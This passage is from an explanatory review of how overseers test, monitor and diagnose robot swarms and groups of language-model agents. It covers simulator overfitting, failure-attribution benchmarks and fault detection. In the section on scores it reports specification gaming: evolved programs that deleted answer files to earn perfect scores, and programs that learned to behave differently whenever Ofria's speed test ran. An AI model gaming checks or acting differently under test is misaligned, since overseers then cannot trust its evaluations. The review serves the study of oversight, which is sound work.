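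Scores fell in the altered simulator too, so they can drop even when the new environment is no more complex than the original. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the hand-picked simulator with many random variations on the original and got similar results.

In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) then checked whether altered simulators can predict results on real robots. They gathered 1,021 controllers for 45 missions from seven earlier studies, all designed in the same simulator and already tested on e-puck robots. For controllers made by neural-network methods, the original simulator typically predicted about six times the real score. The hand-picked altered simulator's typical error was still as large as the real score. For controllers made from modules or by people, both simulators were typically off by about 30%.

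Choosing between controllers was harder. Across 43,520 pairs, the original simulator correctly predicted which controller would do better in reality 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The altered simulator was right 54% of the time. When the two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a set of modules, the figures were 51% and 67%. Neither simulator was much use for comparing controllers from the same family.

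The altered simulator might have predicted better simply because it was more realistic. To test this, Ligot and Birattari used each simulator to design new controllers for foraging and aggregation, then ran all 80 controllers on real swarms.

| Method | Simulator used for design | Average drop in score on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Original | 29% |
| Chocolate | Altered | 25% |
| EvoStick | Original | 81% |
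| EvoStick | Altered | 86% |

Designing in the altered simulator made no clear difference. It therefore seems to be a better test because it differs from the simulator used for design, which fits the overfitting explanation. An overseer can likewise keep some test conditions out of training, though those conditions lose their value as a test once designers start optimising for them.

### Ten boats on open water

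An outdoor experiment had much better results. For *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), Duarte, Costa and colleagues built ten boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about €300. The boats found their positions by GPS and broadcast them by radio to others within 40 metres. The researchers used a simple simulator to evolve neural networks for four tasks. It modelled the boats' motion from measurements but left out the physics of water.

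The researchers added errors to the simulated sensor readings and varied the boats' top speeds, the current, the starting positions and the number of boats from run to run. They then tested the three best controllers for each task on a partly enclosed stretch of water in Lisbon, mostly with eight boats. The wind blew at 15 to 40 kilometres an hour, and the boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulation.

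- **Homing.** The boats followed a series of waypoints about as well as in simulation, staying around ten metres from each on average after reaching it.
- **Dispersion.** Each boat had to stay 20 metres from its nearest neighbour. In simulation, all three controllers had an average error of about one metre. On the water, the best had an error of two metres and the other two did considerably worse, because the boats held their positions by circling and the real circles were larger.
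- **Clustering.** One controller did better than in simulation, one did worse and one did about the same. Results depended heavily on whether the boats started within radio range of each other.
- **Monitoring.** The boats covered three differently shaped areas better than in simulation, because some real boats were faster than the simulated ones.

Motors often cut out for a while, leaving a boat stationary or going in circles. The simulation hadn't included these faults, but they didn't seriously harm the group's performance. In a separate monitoring run, the researchers removed four of the eight boats and later added two. Coverage fell and rose roughly in proportion to the number of boats.

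### Why the boats did better

The choice of algorithm doesn't explain the difference, because Duarte and colleagues used NEAT, one of the methods that failed on the e-pucks. Simply using noise and random starting positions doesn't explain it either, because both studies did so.

Crowding is a more likely reason. In the monitoring task, each of the eight boats had an average of 1,250 square metres of water, equal to a square about 60 boat lengths wide. Each e-puck had a square about seven robot widths across. The boats' score also fell sharply if any two came within three metres of each other, so evolution favoured controllers that avoided collisions. The e-puck missions often rewarded robots for crowding together, which is when the simulator was least accurate.

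The boats also trained in groups of five to ten, while the e-puck swarms always had 20 members. Duarte and colleagues could choose sensors and scores to suit their tasks, whereas Hasselmann and colleagues ruled out adjustments for individual missions. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered.

The studies also used different standards for success. The boat study did not compare its controllers with a random walk, and it tested only the best ones, usually three times each, so it shows that evolved controllers can work outdoors but not that a typical one will.

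In *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the robot itself changes, using two kinds of ground robot with equivalent abilities. A controller designed for one could sometimes work on the other, but running the design method again for the new robot gave better results. A good test result may therefore be better evidence about the design method than about how its controllers will perform on new hardware.

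More realistic simulators would help, but Kuckling doubts they can solve the problem for swarms. No simulation matches reality exactly, and simulating thousands of robots in great detail would take more computing power than designers can reasonably get.

### Meeting the score but not the goal

Even a perfect simulator would not correct a badly chosen score. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolution surprising the people who used it. They chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. But they think the most common kind is probably a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score.

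In one case, researchers evolved computer programs and scored each by how closely its output matched a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. This raised the other programs' scores too, so the scores couldn't show which program was responsible. The researchers found the cause by inspecting the programs.

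In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their record of the board to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed. The player's win count was correct, but it no longer measured skill at the game.

In the experiments with blue lights, Mitri and colleagues expected robots competing for food to stay dark when they reached it. Some still lit up but drove behind the food, where other robots couldn't see the light. These robots evolved under competition, so their behavior doesn't show what a group score would produce.

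The case most relevant to an overseer involved programs that copied themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady at first but then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

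Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because some tasks made programs copy faster and programs evolved to do those tasks only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still speed up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. The earlier tests had removed programs that were fast during testing and left those that were fast only at other times, so programs evolved to pass without any intent to deceive.

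Some cases combine both problems. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game's physics and let them walk straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues advise designers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for loopholes as an adversary would.

### Hundreds of agents in three dilemmas

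Language-model agents can also do well in a small test and badly in a large group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with three games in which each agent can gain at the group's expense:

- **Public goods.** Each agent keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
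- **Collective risk.** Each agent again keeps or gives up a point. If at least half give theirs up, the group avoids a disaster and everyone gets two points.
- **Common resource.** Agents harvest from a shared stock, such as a forest, either moderately or heavily. The stock grows back unless they take too much.

The researchers asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, because querying a model for every move of every agent would have cost too much. Half the prompts told the model to favour the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half told it to favour itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in all. The agents couldn't communicate, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

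The researchers first mixed cooperative and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored each group's total from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). Every model's groups did worse as the share of selfish strategies grew, but at different rates. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, while Claude's and GPT's results collapsed once the cooperative share fell to about 40%.

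The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes. Users played in random groups and tended to copy others who had scored higher. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Game | Group result, groups of 4 | Group result, groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
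| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The rules of the public goods game help explain the difference. An agent that contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64, so it loses nearly twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators by chance. These groups do very well, which encourages other users to copy them.

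These agents were fixed programs, not live models that could talk or change strategy, and real users don't choose an assistant only by its score. The exact results also depended on how strongly users favoured high scorers, although larger groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

### What changes between a test and real use

A test with few agents can miss a failure that appears only in larger groups, as the naming game also showed. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, even the all-cooperative groups reached only about 50% of the possible value. A developer who tested only groups of four would have approved these strategies.

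Tests also tend to use copies of one model, while deployed agents may meet many other models. In the public goods game, groups with a majority of selfish GPT strategies had almost the worst possible result. Yet 65% of users ended up with those strategies when they could copy one another in groups of 64. The strategies spread for the same reason that helping dies out when an algorithm selects robots by their own scores. Testing each model only with its own copies would not have revealed this spread.

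The environment changes too. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers that together overloaded some small code-hosting websites while collecting training data from them. A test that gives each agent its own copy of a website can't produce this failure.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, compare the differences a single agent meets between testing and deployment with those in robotics. Test tools usually return correct results at once, while real ones may be slow, return partial results or fail. Users' requests also vary. In one study they cite, GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its settings in Chinese when the tool required English.

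Such errors can add up when agents depend on one another. Suppose a job needs five agents to each use a tool correctly, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. At GPT-5's rates, the job would succeed 48% of the time in English but 19% of the time in Chinese.

Many tests also replace human users with language models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two resulting problems. Simulated users may behave differently from people, for example in how they ask for clarification, and automatic scores may not match people's judgments of whether the agent succeeded.

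The length of a test can reverse its result. In the common resource game, each agent gets two points a round if everyone harvests moderately. If everyone harvests heavily, each agent gets four points in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the stock is gone. In a one-round test, the heavy harvesters would score twice as much as the moderate ones. After two rounds the groups are level, and after 20 rounds the moderate harvesters have 40 points each, while the heavy harvesters still have four.

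### Robotics remedies for language-model agents

Developers have begun to use some of these remedies with language-model agents. The closest match to the boats' noisy simulator is varying an agent's conditions during training, for example by rewording requests or making tools fail at random. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 method that trains tool-using agents under randomised conditions, and several tests that add such disturbances. They also cite ShieldAgent, which checks an agent's actions against safety rules before they take effect, much as some robot controllers block unsafe movements.

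Other ideas in their paper are still proposals. One is to learn how real tools differ from simulated ones and correct the simulation to match, as roboticists have done for movement. Another is to make disturbances gradually worse during training. The paper is mainly a research agenda and focuses on single agents, so it offers little evidence about groups.

Malenfant's checking game is closer to a group version of the altered-simulator test. When Malenfant changed which option was unsafe, the optimised instructions failed, but the agents rewarded in training for useful checks kept making them. This suggests that a better training reward can reduce overfitting in a team.

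Like Chocolate, Willis and colleagues' method has each agent follow a fixed program that people can read, test and reject before using it. But they didn't compare these programs with live agents, so their results don't show whether restricting agents to fixed programs makes behaviour in tests a better guide to behaviour in use.

Hasselmann and colleagues concluded that only experiments with real robots give a reliable picture. The equivalent for language-model agents would be a trial with real tools, a realistic mix of models and as many agents as the final system will have. Such a trial can cause harm if the agents can send emails or change live websites, so an overseer would have to start with few agents and limited permissions. The overseer would then learn little from the early stages about problems that appear only in large groups.

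## How can the responsible agents be found after a failure?

When a group fails, its overseer has to decide which agent to repair, retrain or remove. Some overseers know only that the group failed, while others have video of the members' movements or a transcript of everything the agents wrote. Better records allow faster ways of finding the responsible agent, but even a complete transcript doesn't always identify a single one.

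### Replacing agents and running the group again

An overseer who sees only outcomes can still experiment if the group can repeat its task and working spare agents are available. Suppose one agent out of 64 is faulty, and the group fails whenever that agent takes part. The overseer can replace one agent at a time until the group succeeds, which is like measuring each agent's difference reward with a working agent as the default. This takes about 32 tests on average and 63 at most, because if 63 replacements haven't helped, the last agent must be the faulty one.

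Halving is much faster. The overseer replaces 32 agents and runs the group again. If the group now succeeds, the faulty agent is among the 32 that left, and if it still fails, the faulty agent is among the 32 that stayed. The next test splits those 32 suspects into two sets of 16, and the search continues until one agent remains:

64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

That takes six tests. A group of 10,000 would need at most 14, but if each test required an 88-hour run, like the one on the Navier–Stokes problem, the search would take up to 51 days.

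Noise adds many more runs. Suppose each working agent delivers 10 items a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the faulty one delivers nothing. The daily total then averages 640 if the overseer has replaced the faulty agent and 630 if not, with a standard deviation of about 24 either way. The overseer can average the totals over *m* days and check whether the result is above or below 635. The chance of a wrong answer is

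Φ(−5√*m* / 24),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a 95% chance that all six answers are right, each can be wrong only 0.85% of the time, which requires 132 days per test. The whole search takes about 790 days instead of six. Replacing one agent at a time would take up to 14,400.

The overseer can do better by replacing a different random half of the agents each day and comparing the group's results on days with and without each agent. Each day then provides evidence about all 64 agents, and roughly 500 days are enough.

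Some faults occur only when two particular agents both take part. For example, one agent may write dates with the day first while another reads them with the month first. A random split puts the two in different halves 51% of the time. If the overseer then tests each half separately, filling the empty places with working agents, both tests succeed. An overseer who tests only one half will wrongly conclude that the fault lies in the other. The later tests in the search will also succeed, and it will end at an agent that probably had no part in the fault.

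Putting the cleared agents back before each test avoids this. The search then ends at either the writer or the reader, depending on how the overseer split the group. If it ends at the writer, the overseer can run the writer with 63 working agents. The group will succeed, which shows that another agent was also involved in the failure. Six more tests, with the writer always present, will find the reader, for a total of 13 tests. An overseer who skips the extra tests will replace the writer, see the group succeed, and never learn that the reader was involved.

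Replacing a faulty agent also requires a spare without the same fault. If the agents are copies of one language model and the model itself causes the error, a new copy will probably repeat it.

### Finding the robot that behaves differently

Film or sensor readings let an overseer examine the robots without rerunning the task. According to *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, fault detection in swarms relies on comparing what a robot does with what it should be doing. In one system, robots flash their lights in unison, and if one stops, its neighbours detect a fault. In another, robots simulate how their neighbours should behave and check whether their actual behaviour differs.

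These methods need to know the correct behaviour in advance. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, instead treat whatever most robots are doing as normal. Each robot watches those within a metre and answers six yes-or-no questions about each of them:

- Has it usually had a neighbour within 15 centimetres?
- Has it usually had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away?
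- Has it covered more than 15% of the distance possible at full speed in the last ten seconds?
- Does it turn while moving at least 5% of the time?
- Does it turn that often when other robots are near?
- Does it turn that often when none are near?

The answers form one of 64 patterns. Neighbours compare their answers and take the majority view. Each robot then runs a classifier, modelled on the immune system, that learns to tolerate common patterns and reacts to rare ones. If a robot's pattern looks abnormal in most checks over nine seconds, its observer votes against it. The swarm needs more than five votes to reach a decision.

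This approach could catch a robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked, the kind that did the most damage in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment. In a moving swarm, its neighbours would detect that it wasn't covering any distance. In simulations with 20 e-pucks that gathered, dispersed, flocked, homed in on a landmark or foraged, Tarapore and colleagues found that the system detected faults promptly and raised few false alarms. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen later applied the approach to real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019).

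A faulty robot can still look normal. If its motors fail in a cluster of stopped robots, it behaves like its neighbours. It may also move correctly but carry the wrong items, a fault that none of the six questions covers. A healthy robot with a rare job, such as a lone scout, can look faulty. The method also suits broken robots better than dishonest ones, because the three questions about turning rely partly on what the observed robot reports about itself.

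Comparison with the group fails altogether when most of the group has the same fault. Chin and Pinciroli (2025), in *BayesCPF*, studied swarms in which every robot's floor sensor gradually got worse. Their robots had to estimate what share of the floor was black. If the true share is *f* and a sensor is right with probability *b*, the robot sees black with probability

*q* = *bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*).

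On a floor that is 80% black, a perfect sensor reads black 80% of the time and a sensor with 70% accuracy reads black 62% of the time. A robot that has the swarm's estimate of *f*, the fraction of the floor that is black, can therefore work out how much its sensor has degraded. On a floor that is half black, both sensors read black 50% of the time, so the frequency of black readings doesn't reveal the fault. Chin and Pinciroli used this relationship to let robots recalibrate themselves, and it worked better on floors where one colour was clearly more common.

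### Learning a robot's controller from film

Outlier detection can flag an odd robot without revealing what rule the normal ones follow. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) worked out that rule from recordings of how the robots moved, without data on what their sensors detected. The robots used the four-number gathering controller, which sets the speeds of the two wheels when a robot detects another and when it doesn't.

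An obvious approach is to search for the controller whose movements differ least from the recorded ones, but Li and colleagues proved that this gives the wrong answer. A robot's left wheel runs at −0.7 when it detects nothing, which is 91.2% of the time, and at 1.0 otherwise. An imitator in the same swarm detects other robots at different moments, so changing speed at those moments adds to the mismatch. The smallest squared error comes from a constant speed equal to the average,

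0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0 ≈ −0.55.

In their tests, the search settled near −0.54 whether or not the robot detected anything. It had found a robot that ignores its sensor.

Turing Learning replaces the fixed measure of difference with judges that evolve alongside the candidate controllers. Generative adversarial networks, which others invented independently to produce realistic images, use essentially the same idea.

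1. Put a robot running a candidate controller among ten originals, and record every robot's speed and turning for ten seconds.
2. Have each judge, a small neural network, label every recording as an original or an imitation.
3. Score each candidate by the share of judges it fooled. Score each judge by averaging the share of originals and the share of imitations that it labelled correctly.
4. Keep and vary the best candidates and the best judges, then repeat.

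After 1,000 generations in simulation, the average errors in the four speeds were between 0.01 and 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten physical robots, two of them running candidates, 100 generations took five hours and the errors were between 0.01 and 0.08. Forty physical robots using the recovered controller gathered much as the originals did.

Researchers can then use the judges to look for faulty robots without having to define a fault. Li and colleagues tested this on 14,641 controllers, counting a robot as abnormal only if the judge rejected it in all ten trials. The judge that evolution ranked highest was right 62% to 80% of the time in most generations, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate judge was right more than 95% of the time, but the researchers could identify it only by testing every judge on behaviour they knew to be abnormal.

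The ranking was misleading because late in evolution nearly all the imitations closely resembled the original. Judges that specialised in detecting the remaining small differences scored well but could miss a robot that behaved very differently. An overseer would therefore need examples of abnormal behaviour to choose a good judge. The method also assumes that all the original robots run the same controller, so a mixed team would probably need separate judges for each role.

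### Finding the mistake in a transcript

Language-model agents leave a written record, so an overseer can search it for the mistake. Identifying which agent, and which of its steps, caused a group to fail is called *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for automating this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents that were answering questions with tools such as web browsers.

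Three experts labelled each failure with one agent and one step. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In symbols, let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ′ is the run with one mistake corrected, the mistake is decisive when

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

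Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the mistakes in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of group in the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
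| Whole transcript at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole transcript at once helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it struggled to pick out one step in a long text. Reading step by step focused it on the current step, but it had to decide before seeing the consequences. All three methods almost never found the right step in transcripts of more than 90 steps.

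The verdicts were more useful when combined across failures. All three methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One, a hand-built team, had caused the most failures. An overseer can therefore use the verdicts to decide which agent to improve first, even though they are often wrong about individual failures.

### Better records and better judges

Part of the difficulty was that the transcripts contained what the agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent reports the wrong year, it may have misread a correct document or copied an error from the summary it received, and developers can tell which only by seeing its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be traced reliably from outputs alone.

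A new benchmark, TraceElephant, was built from 220 failures in three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate modules. It includes the input and output of every step and a description of the system. The judge was again GPT-4o. It could now look up individual steps, and it was given the correct answer or the test results.

| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
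| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and replay | 67% | 33% |

For the replays, the judge picked up to three suspect steps. A program then reran the system from each step, with the input changed to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. This tests whether the local problem goes away, not whether the group would eventually have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped the replays early because many tasks failed even after a correction, and longer replays added noise.

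Early mistakes remained hard to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found the right step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that began in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later.

Newer models are much better judges. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The table compares three of them with GPT-4o's best result from the three methods above. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Combining two of the three methods raised GPT-4o's accuracy in finding the right step in long transcripts to 12%.

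| Judge | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The long-transcript figures for the newer models are consistent with a test on only 28 transcripts. In a test that small, a single transcript changes the result by 3.6 percentage points, so the order of these models means little. Their lead over GPT-4o is much larger than 3.6 points, but they still missed the step in about half of the short transcripts and more than 60% of the long ones. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes tracing dependencies between steps, also describes existing methods as weaker on long transcripts.

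Zheng and colleagues mainly tested whether models' internal activity contains information about the failure that is missing from their answers. They studied seven small open models using *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With the best of three prompting methods, one version of Qwen named the right step in 14% of the short transcripts, while a probe reading the same model's activity found it in 48%. Part of the gap may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where mistakes usually occur, because only the probe had learned from labelled failures.

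Some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, focused on the failing step, while others shaped the answer. The researchers used this division in a technique they call *grafting*, which takes a vote among the heads that locate the step and passes the winning step to the heads that shape the answer. Grafting raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14% to 30%. It requires access to a model's internals, so an overseer can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

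### Is there always one responsible agent?

All these scores treat each failure as having one correct answer. Suppose a researcher agent reports a false figure and a verifier agent fails to catch it. Correcting either agent would have saved the task. Under the 2025 definition, the researcher is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the group could still have recovered until the check failed. The two benchmarks can therefore have different correct answers for the same transcript. Replaying the task cannot show which is right, because the definitions differ only in how they assign responsibility.

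Other failures have no decisive agent in the strict sense. If one agent uses the wrong price and another applies the wrong tax rate, correcting only one mistake still leaves the total wrong. Zhang and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps also go right. The earlier mistake then counts as decisive, although correcting it alone would not have fixed the total.

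The fault can also be in how the agents work together. In the date example, each agent follows a reasonable convention, and the failure comes from the lack of a shared one. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* notes that diagnosing a robot team has to cover faults in the team's plan and coordination. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where agents flooded a system with requests, replacing one of many agents would have made little difference because the others were doing the same thing.

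The TraceElephant annotators agreed more on which agent was responsible for a failure than on which step was. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They all used the same definition of responsibility.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators more freedom by having three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two, and 56% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

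In and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them and scored language models on how well they reproduced the ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run three times per failure, scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's long transcripts and 0.79 on the shorter transcripts. A random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively. Combinations of single runs from three different models scored higher, up to 0.50 on the long transcripts and 0.82 on the shorter ones.

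They conclude that language models seemed bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That explains only some of the low scores, since newer models also do much better when only one answer counts. Matching the experts' ranking also doesn't prove that the top-ranked step caused the failure, because nobody corrected that step and ran the group again.

For repairs, a ranked list of agents may be more useful than naming a single agent. The list can include both the researcher that made the error and the verifier that missed it, and the developer can then fix whichever is easier to fix or more likely to fail again. The best repair may be a rule for all the agents rather than a change to either one's abilities. For example, requiring every agent to write the month as a word would prevent the date error, whichever agent the overseer blames.

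## What can an overseer check besides the final outcome?

An overseer can look for problems before a group fails. Before deployment, the overseer can explore what the agents can do together or try to prove that they will behave as required. Once the group is running, the overseer can measure how much the agents depend on one another, and can also change what they see of one another. Each of these checks needs something besides the group score, such as a simulator, a model of every agent or a record of what each agent did.

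### Exploring what a swarm can do

A designer who evolves robots to gather in one place learns little about what else the same robots could do. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, looked for the full range of behaviors. They simulated 24 identical robots with the one-bit sensor that Gauci and colleagues had used for gathering, then added a second sensor at an angle. A two-sensor controller consists of eight wheel speeds and the angle. Allowing 21 values for each speed and ten for the angle gives about 380 billion controllers, far too many to watch.

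Novelty search can explore such a space, but it needs a numerical description of each swarm's behaviour. Experts had previously written five formulas for this, including average speed and how widely the robots scatter. Mattson and Brown trained a neural network to produce five numbers instead:

1. Simulate 10,000 random controllers and turn the robots' paths at the end of each run into a small grey picture.
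2. Train the network to give similar numbers to a picture and a cropped, rotated copy of it, and different numbers to other pictures.
3. Show a person some of the pictures. The person puts each one in a known class or starts a new class, and the network learns to place pictures from the same class close together.
4. Run novelty search for 100 generations of 100 controllers, using the network's numbers to decide what is new.
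5. Group the results into 12 or 16 clusters and show the person a typical example of each.

The third step takes little human effort, because twenty labelled pictures, five from each of four classes, provide 600 comparisons in which two pictures belong to the same class and a third does not. The researchers also saved computing time by discarding controllers that would make robots move very slowly, spin on the spot or ignore each other. This cut the share of aimless swarms in a random sample from 78% to 40%.

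With one sensor, the new method found all six known classes of behaviour, counting aimless movement as one, while the experts' formulas found 5.8 on average. With two sensors, the new method averaged 6.1 classes and the formulas averaged 5.1. The experiments also revealed two behaviours that nobody had reported for such simple robots. In one, a ring of robots circles inside another ring. In the other, the robots follow a loop with a dent in it. The dented loop appeared once in 160 random samples, and the new method never found it. Failing to find a dangerous behaviour therefore doesn't prove that it is impossible.

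Automatic search did worse when the robots in a swarm ran two different controllers. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023) reports 23 behaviours across all its experiments, 18 of them new for robots of this kind. In one, a line of robots chases the others, and in another, some robots fence in a group that is spreading out. But novelty search followed by clustering found fewer than nine behaviours per search on average, because much of what the algorithm classed as new looked aimless to a person.

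The researchers then dropped the clustering and showed a person the three most novel swarms after each of 50 generations. This raised the average to 16.7 behaviours, compared with about 12 when the person looked at 150 random swarms. Each search took a modest 5,000 simulated swarms and 150 human judgements.

Only the researchers judged which behaviours were distinct, though, and other people might have divided them differently. The simulated robots also had perfect sensors and slid past one another without friction. Hasselmann and colleagues suspected that their e-pucks got stuck because of errors in modelling friction. Real robots might therefore be unable to do everything in this catalogue, and might do things that are missing from it.

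### One circle, four explanations

What an overseer makes of a group's behaviour also depends on what the overseer already knows. Vega and Nowzari offer four explanations for their six agents circling a point:

- They are parts of one rigid object, like the figures on a merry-go-round, so nothing has emerged.
- They are separate objects moved by the same outside force. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
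- They are robots that turn one way when they detect another robot and the other way when they don't. This is weak emergence, which people usually have in mind when they speak of a swarm.
- They are robots whose controllers someone designed specifically to form a circle around a target. Vega and Nowzari also class this as weak emergence, but not as a swarm.

All four can produce exactly the same film. Two observers with different background knowledge may therefore disagree about whether anything has emerged, and watching longer may not settle it.

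An overseer who can safely disturb the group can learn things about it that watching alone would not reveal. If the overseer holds one agent still, the others will stop if they are all parts of a rigid object, carry on if a current is moving them, and change course if they are robots that react to their neighbours. Moving the target would affect only robots that steer by it.

### Proving that robots will flash together

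*Model checking* can cover cases that nobody thought to test. A program works through the states that a model of the system can reach and checks them against a stated requirement. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) applied a related method to one small property, whether robots that flash their lights will end up flashing in unison.

Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by a fixed number, such as 1.3, or resets it to 0 if the result would be 1 or more.

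Suppose two robots start with their clocks at 0 and 0.5. The second robot flashes first, and the first robot's clock jumps from 0.5 to 0.65. When that robot flashes, the second robot's clock jumps from 0.35 to 0.455. At the ninth flash, both clocks reset to 0 and the robots stay together from then on. If *x* is the clock of the robot that did not just flash, its counterpart after the next flash is

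*x*′ = 1.3(1 − *x*),

unless this is 1 or more, in which case the robots have synchronised. The equation has one balance point, at 1.3/2.3 ≈ 0.565. From any other value, each flash makes the distance from the balance point 1.3 times larger, so the robots eventually synchronise. But if their clocks start exactly at the balance point, they take turns flashing forever. Tests with random starting times would almost certainly miss this exception.

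Two robots are simple enough to analyse by hand, but the number of combined states grows exponentially as robots are added. If each robot is either waiting or adjusting its clock, ten robots have 1,024 combined states and 100 robots have about 10³⁰. The number of possible transitions between these states can grow even faster. In the researchers' most direct model, one robot had three transitions and eight robots had 58,728. Rewriting the model without changing the robots' behaviour reduced the figure for eight robots to 1,032, but this took careful work that is hard to automate.

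The clocks add another difficulty because they can take infinitely many values, so the program tracks ranges that are certain to contain every possible reading. If only part of a range would pass 1 after a flash, the program has to follow both possibilities. The ranges are slightly too wide, so the program sometimes follows possibilities that could never occur.

The first analyses handled at most seven robots and stopped before the robots had synchronised. After several improvements, the program proved synchronisation for 280 robots in less than four minutes, provided that every clock's starting value was known exactly. That proof covers only one starting arrangement, which an ordinary simulation could also have tested. When each clock could start anywhere within a range of just 0.01, the program succeeded with two robots but ran out of time with three.

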